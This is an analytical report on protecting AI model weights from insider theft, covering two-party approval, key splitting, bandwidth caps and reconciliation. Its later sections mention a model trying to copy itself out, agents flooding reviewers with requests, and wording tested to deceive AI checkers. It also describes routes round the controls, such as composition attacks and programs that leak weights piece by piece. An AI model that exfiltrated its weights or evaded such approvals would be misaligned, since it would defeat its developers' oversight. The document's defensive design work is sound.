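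Block leave is less useful for guarding model weights than for guarding money, because a thief who has already copied the weights has nothing left to do that a stand-in could discover. It might help against an employee who leaks each new model, or who has to smuggle out a file in pieces because the developer limits how fast data can leave. Cutting off his access for two weeks would interrupt the theft, and a stand-in might ask why one of his automated jobs had failed.

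Job rotation could even make theft more likely. Suppose ten people can each copy the weights alone, and the company replaces all ten every year. After three years, 30 people have had the opportunity. If 1% of employees are corrupt, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of them was corrupt is 26%, compared with 9.6% if the same ten people had stayed. Rotation raises this chance at a bank too, but a dishonest clerk's successor may find evidence of the fraud in the books.

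### Anthropic's two-party control

In October 2024 Anthropic planned to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" by requiring several people to authorize access and by reviewing all production code. It put a version of the plan into practice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. Anthropic described two-party authorization as an established practice at other security-conscious organizations.

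An employee who wants access to the weights must first prove her identity with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough. She must also give a justification, and a second person must authorize the request when she makes it. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

Anthropic explained that this made an attacker who compromised any one account less likely to reach the weights. That mainly defends against outsiders. How well the control works against a dishonest employee depends on what the second person checks. Anthropic's description does not specify this, or whether the approver may come from the same team.

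Anthropic's standard covered "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as those who have persistent access to such systems or can request it for a limited time. "Sophisticated" therefore refers to an employee's access rather than her skill. Anyone who can submit a request under the two-party control appears to be excluded. A similar standard for a bank vault would exclude theft by people who know a combination.

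Until 14 May 2025, the exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the changelog in which the company explained why it widened the exclusion. The weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought those employees added little to the risk.

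This argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer. It is much weaker if the thief publishes them, because one employee could then give the model to anyone with enough computing power.

The exclusion remained in 2026, but Anthropic explained it differently. In its February risk report, the company still required a second employee to approve access to weights and other sensitive resources. It wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". A year earlier, it had argued that its models did not warrant protection against such insiders. Anthropic is now more candid about the difficulty, and its newer explanation gives outsiders less reason to assume the gap is harmless.

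Anthropic thinks the industry will eventually need to close the gap. For models that could replace all of a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, its July 2026 policy recommends that developers make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The company says it cannot commit to following these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

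Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. This should lower the risk of theft, but it also suggests that some accounts still had standing access nearly two years after Anthropic planned to remove it. Whoever controls such an account may be able to avoid the approval step.

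### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

Anthropic also depends on the companies whose computers run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude and develop their own models. The 2025 standard listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers Anthropic meant to stop.

In November 2025 a critic argued online that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. The critic said that if a senior executive at a company hosting Claude approved, an espionage team could get practically unlimited physical access to machines running it, and a competent team could then extract the weights. The critic thought this unlikely and did not consider the hosting arrangements especially reckless, but objected that Anthropic had promised protection it probably could not provide.

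Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including on cloud providers, without exception. He would not discuss particular partners. Another employee said the scenario fell outside the policy because of its exclusion for insiders.

The critic objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees. The staff member then said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and did not know why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against hosts' employees who could reach the machines but lacked that authorization, though he did not know all the details.

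The difference in wording affects how many of the hosts' employees the standard covers. If the exclusion applies to everyone with access to the machines, it may include many of those employees, and the promise about corporate espionage means little when the spies work for the host. If it applies only to people with authorized access to the weights, the standard covers most of the hosts' staff, and Anthropic has to be able to keep them from getting the weights.

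Another participant argued that it could. Amazon designed its Nitro computers so that no Amazon employee can reach a customer's data, and NCC Group, the security firm that reconstructed the Bybit theft, found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access had a long history of defeating hardware protections. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats and approval of access. But neither side produced an audit of the machines that hold Claude's weights, so the exchange did not settle whether Anthropic was complying.

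### Other developers and the law

OpenAI described a similar rule in June 2024. Access to storage that held its research models' weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set period. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had published a framework with a security level at which people outside the core research team could no longer obtain raw weights on their own authority. In 2025 it set its targets using security levels from RAND, an American research institute.

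Meta's 2025 framework limited access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. In August 2025 xAI said its security was enough to stop a motivated thief without government backing. Neither statement commits the company to requiring a second approver. The four companies' statements are all too old to establish their practices at the end of 2026.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. Anthropic's standard covers some insiders but excludes those with the most access, so whether it would be enough depends on how regulators interpret the code.

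A company can write a suitable document without much difficulty, but showing that employees follow it is harder. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the European code. It provides sample wording for a hypothetical developer and leaves sections for the developer to complete.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own published framework. However, Anthropic addresses such laws in compliance documents separate from its scaling policy, so a breach of that policy would not automatically violate SB 53. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act specifically requires a second person to approve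 access to weights.

SB 53 treats a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition that would include any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights. That definition would suit weights better, because a thief could hold them for months before anyone came to harm.

### What outsiders have checked

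Anthropic has published more about its approval rule than most companies do about their internal security, but few of its statements come with independent evidence:

| Statement | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| A second person approves access to weights | Anthropic's own description in 2025 and 2026 |
| Protections will remain at least as strong as ASL-3 | A commitment, under which individual controls may change |
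| AI will search central records for misconduct by insiders | A goal for January 2027 |
| General security meets standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Certifications that required outside audits |
| Anthropic follows the main procedures in its scaling policy | A commitment to commission an outside review about once a year |

The certifications are real outside checks, but they cover a company's security in general. They don't show that an auditor tried to obtain Claude's weights without a second approval and failed. Anthropic also hired outsiders to audit its early design for ASL-3, who suggested important improvements. A design audit can establish that the rule makes sense, but not that employees follow it every day. The annual review of the scaling policy will examine procedure, not results.

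Anthropic also withholds details that would help an outsider judge the rule. It removed some content about the two-party control from the public version of its February report, citing public safety. In August it listed ten controls, including two-party approval, and redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to ai.rud.is. The approval rule may therefore have exceptions that the public cannot see. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls in general.

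It is sensible to keep such a list from the public, because a thief could use it to decide where to start, but an independent auditor still needs to see it. At Allfirst, John Rusnak used an exception to the rule on confirming trades to hide his losses.

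## Designing multi-party authorization for access to model weights

Anthropic's published rule requires a second person to approve access to weights and makes the permission expire, but it does not specify what the approver checks. A full design must also specify who may request access, what the approver sees, how the software enforces the decision and who compares the records afterwards. Banks have answered each of these questions for payments, often after a loss.

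Applying financial institutions' controls to model weights is mostly inference. Even a good design would protect only the weights. RAND points out in a later report that knowledge of how to train a model is much harder to contain, because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories.

### Two published specifications

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with about 30 experts to describe five levels of security. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

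At level 3, nobody has permanent access to the weights. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights. RAND would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to copy them. Level 4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to access-control code take effect. At level 5, nobody may work with the system alone.

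Some of the experts thought model weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for security level 5, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from AI companies. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, the highest of which is for custodians of the weights. Two authorized people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve sensitive operations on the weights. Two must also be present in the rooms that house the systems, and anyone who is not a custodian needs an escort there.

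The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that run only code the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot type commands inside an enclave, but they can use approved programs to train, run and study the model there. They can do other experiments elsewhere.

The March 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and its authors expect to revise it substantially. They also doubt that a private company can, without government help, vet its staff well enough to keep out people recruited by a state.

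In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet reach level 5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers can now build level 5 facilities with proven technology, but only to run finished models, with fixed software and few outside connections. Researchers who are still changing a model need more freedom than these restrictions allow.

### Sorting operations by harm

Banks let a clerk send small payments alone because checking everything equally would exhaust the checkers. A developer can similarly sort operations by how much harm one misuse could do:

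| Operation | Who may request it | Approvals | Permission lasts for | Banking precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model through a fixed interface | Any authorized employee | None per use, but limits on volume | Until the next access review | Small payments within a clerk's limit |
| Run new code on the weights | Up to 100 researchers | One reviewer | One run | Maker-checker approval |
| Read the weights directly in an isolated room | Up to 50 people | A reviewer, and a custodian who stays in the room | Four hours | Two employees at a vault |
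| Copy the weights out | Up to 20 people | A reviewer, a custodian and an executive | One copy to one place | Extra approval for the largest wires |
| Change the access system | A small engineering team | A reviewer and a custodian, after 24 hours | One change | Separate control of wire-room access rights |

The headcounts, the executive and the 24-hour wait come from RAND, and the custodian comes from the SL5 draft. The other details are inference.

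A fixed interface might, for example, accept text and return text. The security team has to examine the interface before anyone uses it, much as Clark and Wilson wanted someone to certify each program that could change a bank's ledger. RAND gives the example of a harmless-looking program that reads a single weight by its position. An employee who runs it enough times will have the whole model.

Changes to the access system need strict approval because an engineer who can edit the list of reviewers could add a fictitious person and approve his own request under that name.

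### Choosing who approves

The reviewer and custodian should not report to the requester's manager. Federal Reserve examiners treat a reconciliation done by a manager's assistant as if the manager had done it, and the same reasoning applies to a researcher who approves her boss's request. Putting all the approvers under the executive who has to release the next model on time would repeat Allfirst's mistake, where traders and the people who checked them reported to the same treasurer.

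Reviewers need to understand the work, so they should be researchers or engineers from other teams. The software should choose one at random for each request. If a request is withdrawn and resubmitted, it should go back to the same reviewer, so that requesters can't keep resubmitting until they are assigned a friend.

Each approver should record a decision before seeing anyone else's, because many of the officials in Schikora's bribery experiment gave way after they learned that their partner disagreed. The executive should decide last, because a custodian who sees that a senior executive has already approved copying the weights may find it hard to refuse.

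NIST, the US standards agency whose list of controls the SL5 draft builds on, suggests rotating approval duties to reduce collusion. A developer should rotate requests among a stable group of approvers rather than replace the group every year, which would give more people a chance to steal the weights.

### What the approver sees

Citibank's reviewers approved a payment whose effect they misunderstood, and Bybit's signers approved a request that a doctored web page had disguised. People approving access to weights therefore need a plain description of what will happen, such as "One complete copy of the model, 2 terabytes, will leave the enclave for the Oregon data centre." The software should generate this description from the operation itself and show it on a separate, simple device that the requester cannot alter.

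The device can then sign a fingerprint of the operation, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program or its settings. The enclave recomputes the fingerprint and runs the program only if it matches the signed one. This prevents a requester from changing the program after approval, just as locking a wire transfer prevents changes to an approved payment.

Approving an exact program is also safer than approving four hours of access, during which a researcher could type anything. But a program may run to thousands of lines, and few reviewers will read them all. The reviewer's display should highlight changes since the last approved version and show both the maximum amount of data the program can send out and the total the same person has already taken out this month.

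The running total matters because a thief can combine operations that are harmless on their own. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and found that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest that the chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved order, but say it is unclear whether this would work for ordinary research.

### Splitting the key

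An administrator might bypass an approval program by editing its database. If the developer encrypts the stored weights and splits the key among several people, the administrator still cannot read them. The SL5 draft accepts either split knowledge or an approval workflow, but a careful developer would use both.

With Adi Shamir's method, any k of n people can recover a key, while k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. Suppose the developer has five custodians and requires three. To keep the example small, the key is a number from 0 to 16, and all sums wrap around at 17. The key is 11. A secure device picks two random numbers, 4 and 3, and gives custodian number x the share

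11 + 4x + 3x²

After wrapping around, the five shares are 1, 14, 16, 7 and 4. To recover the key, custodians 1, 2 and 3 combine their shares as follows:

3 × 1 − 3 × 14 + 16 = −23

Adding 17 twice brings this back into range and gives 11, the key.

If only custodians 1 and 2 collude, they can calculate 3 × 1 − 3 × 14, but they don't know custodian 3's share, which they must add to get the key. That share could be any of 17 numbers, and each would give a different key. They are no better off than an outsider guessing at random, and real keys are far too long to guess.

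Three of five is a reasonable choice because the custodians can still recover the key if one is on leave and another is ill. Requiring three of seven would allow for more absences but give a thief more people to approach. At level 5, RAND would allow no other way to recover a lost key, so a developer that lost three of the five shares would lose the weights.

When a custodian leaves, the developer should encrypt the weights with a new key and destroy copies that the old key can open, as a bank changes the vault combination. Issuing new shares of the old key would not be enough, because three former custodians could still combine their old shares.

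The custodians should combine their shares inside a tamper-resistant device. The device should give the key only to a machine that can prove which software it is running. The machine does this through attestation, in which its chip signs a measurement of the software. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes this arrangement, in which a key authority releases a model's key only if the attestation matches an agreed policy. Thiergart and colleagues caution that the makers of commercial AI chips do not claim to protect against physical attacks.

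Asking three custodians to approve every restart would be impractical. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, reports that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. The custodians could instead approve an enclave once, and it would then automatically pass the key to replacement machines that proved they were running the same software.

Key splitting protects stored weights and controls where they can be loaded, but it does not protect the copy in use. A computer still has to decrypt the weights fully to run the model, because computing on encrypted numbers is too slow at this scale, according to an Anthropic paper on confidential inference. A separate control has to stop anyone who gains access to the running copy from sending it out.

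### Bandwidth caps as trading limits

A bank limits the size of a trader's position, which limits the loss even if the trader deceives his manager. A developer can likewise limit how fast data leaves an enclave, so that the weights can leave only slowly even if every approver is corrupt.

A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it out at one million bits per second would take about 185 days. A thief may not need all of it, because a compressed copy can work nearly as well and part of a model may be useful. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

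| Outbound cap per second | Time to remove 2 terabytes | Time to remove a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit | 185 days | 19 days |
| 25 kilobits (5% of the weights a year) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 5 kilobits (1% of the weights a year) | 100 years | 10 years |

The last two rows apply RAND's example limits to this model. RAND suggests 5% a year for all connections at level 4, enforced by hardware such as a slow cable, and 1% at level 3 for people who run their own code.

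The developer has to cap the total data removed as well as each person's share, just as a bank limits a clerk's daily total as well as each payment. RAND gives the example of a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a 1-terabyte model, whereas a 1% limit would allow only 10 gigabytes. Likewise, if the developer runs the model in 40 enclaves, each capped at 25 kilobits per second, they could together send out 1 megabit per second.

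A cap also makes detection useful again. At 1 megabit per second, a thief can copy out about 11 gigabytes a day, roughly half a percent of the model. If staff check the records daily, they have a good chance of stopping the theft before the thief has much of value. If the thief has to keep the transfer going in person, two weeks of mandatory leave will interrupt it.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about caps. Some called them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A limit of 25 kilobits per second allows about a page of text a second, which is plenty for a small research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing more processing inside the enclave, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves. Their draft requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted drives,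 which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft does not yet specify a figure for the cap.

Anthropic had preliminary caps in place by May 2025 and described them as experimental. It reported that setting them had forced it to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect problems. It did not publish the limits.

### Expiry, reconciliation and leave

When a permission expires, the enclave should also stop any program that started under it. Otherwise a researcher could launch a copying job in the last minute of an approved session and leave it running all night.

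Each day, a separate team should compare the approvals with the storage system's record of who read the weights and with a count of the data that left the enclave. A read without an approval may be a theft. An approval without a matching read also needs an explanation, because someone may have reached the weights by a route that the storage system does not record. If a program had permission to send out 10 megabytes and sent 900, either the approver misjudged the program or the requester lied. Punjab National Bank could have run a similar check by comparing its SWIFT messages with its ledger.

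The people under review must not be able to edit any of these records. At level 4, RAND recommends sending logs over a one-way link to a separate network, so that nobody can change them through the link. It also recommends placing in the enclave harmless software that keeps trying to send data out. If an attempt succeeds, or the reconcilers miss one, the developer learns of the weakness before a thief does.

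During block leave, the developer should suspend an employee's rights to request and approve access, and lock away the device that holds her key share. A colleague should take over her automated jobs and find out what each one does.

### Emergency access

A single custodian should be able to disconnect an enclave or cancel a permission. A mistaken shutdown costs money, but the developer can reverse it. Opening an enclave or copying its contents should still require the usual number of people, drawn from an on-call list.

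Emergency access should allow only repairs, as with a bank's break-glass account. An engineer might have up to two hours of access to restart a failed service, but not be able to read the weights, raise the bandwidth cap or alter the logs. Someone outside the team should review the session the next day. At security level 5, RAND would not relax the rules even during an outage.

The most plausible reason for an urgent copy is a fire or flood at the only site that holds the model. The developer can avoid needing one by making an encrypted backup in advance, with full approval, and keeping it at a second site.

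### AI agents as requesters and approvers

Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as possible insiders because the agents act autonomously. An agent that requests access to weights should have its own identity and a human sponsor who is accountable for the request. It also needs a request quota, since an agent that submits 500 requests an hour could wear reviewers down until they approved requests without reading them.

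Agents could serve as extra checkers. An agent can compare every request with the list of registered jobs and read all of a program's code without getting tired. By May 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. A developer could let an agent block a request or refer it to a person, but should not count the agent as one of the required approvers.

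Several copies of one model are not independent approvers, because the same requests can deceive all of them. Suppose a model wrongly approves 10% of malicious requests. If three copies made their mistakes independently, all three would approve only 0.1%. But if half the mistakes come from wording that deceives every copy, all three will approve about 5%, fifty times as many. A thief with access to the same model could also test requests on it until he found wording that worked.

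Like human approvers, agents that check requests should decide separately. If they could see each other's decisions, one agent's mistake might spread to the rest.

A model should not approve access to its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues consider a model that tries to copy itself out a distinct kind of insider threat, although their draft does not yet include measures designed for it. Making such a model an approver would repeat Barings' mistake of letting Nick Leeson run the office that checked his trades.

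### What has been tested

| Part of the design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Key splitting | Mathematical proof |
| A second person's approval | In use at Anthropic, but no published test against a dishonest employee |
| Approvers from other reporting lines who decide separately | Inference from bank failures and bribery experiments |
| A display computed from the operation | Inference from Citibank and Bybit |
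| Key release after attestation | Commercial products exist, but do not meet the SL5 draft's requirements |
| Bandwidth caps | The arithmetic is certain, but experts dispute the practical cost |
| Daily reconciliation | Normal practice in banks, inference for weights |
| Not counting copies of a model as separate approvers | Inference from shared mistakes such as Citibank's |

Nobody appears to have published a test of all these parts working together.

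### A worked example

Suppose a developer adopts the rules above, with 20 reviewers, five custodians, four executives and eight engineers who maintain the access system. Nobody belongs to more than one group or approves their own request. As in the earlier calculations for banks, assume each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The volumes and times are also invented.

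| Operation | Requests a year | Approvers' time per request | Approver hours a year | Chance that a corrupt group could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run new code | 3,120 | 15 minutes | 780 | 11.5% |
| Read directly | 260 | 5 hours, mostly the custodian's time in the room | 1,300 | 0.35% |
| Copy out | 12 | 3 hours | 36 | 0.006% |
| Change the access system | 520 | 90 minutes | 780 | 0.07% |

The last column gives the chance that the group that may make the request and every group that must approve it each include at least one corrupt person. For new code, the chance is 63% for the 100 researchers and 18% for the 20 reviewers, so the chance for both is 11.5%. If any of the 100 researchers could copy the weights alone, the risk would be 63%.

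Approvals take about 2,900 hours a year. If approvers need to be idle a quarter of the time to avoid long queues, staffing them takes about two full-time employees, or roughly $580,000 a year at $150 an hour.

Thieves would choose the weakest route, which is to run code that leaks the weights. Requiring a custodian's approval for that route too would cut the risk from 11.5% to about 0.6% and seems closer to the intent of the SL5 draft. It would add 780 hours, and each custodian would then spend about nine hours a week on approvals. The developer could appoint more custodians, but each one would be another person for a thief to recruit.

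These figures cover only collusion, and they are too low if a foreign state tries to recruit people in several groups. A corrupt researcher may also not need an accomplice if she can hide the leak from an honest reviewer. Suppose the developer plants 50 leaking programs among the requests as a test, and reviewers miss 20 of them, or 40%. The chance that there is a corrupt researcher and her first attempt succeeds is then 63% × 40%, or about 25%.

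Reducing the number of researchers who may run new code from 100 to 30 would lower this to about 10%. Adding approvers would help less if they all overlook the same problem, as Citibank's did. A leak that looks like ordinary results may also get past the reconcilers, leaving only the bandwidth cap to slow it. At 1 megabit per second, a useful tenth of the model could leak out in 19 days, while at 25 kilobits per second it would take two years.
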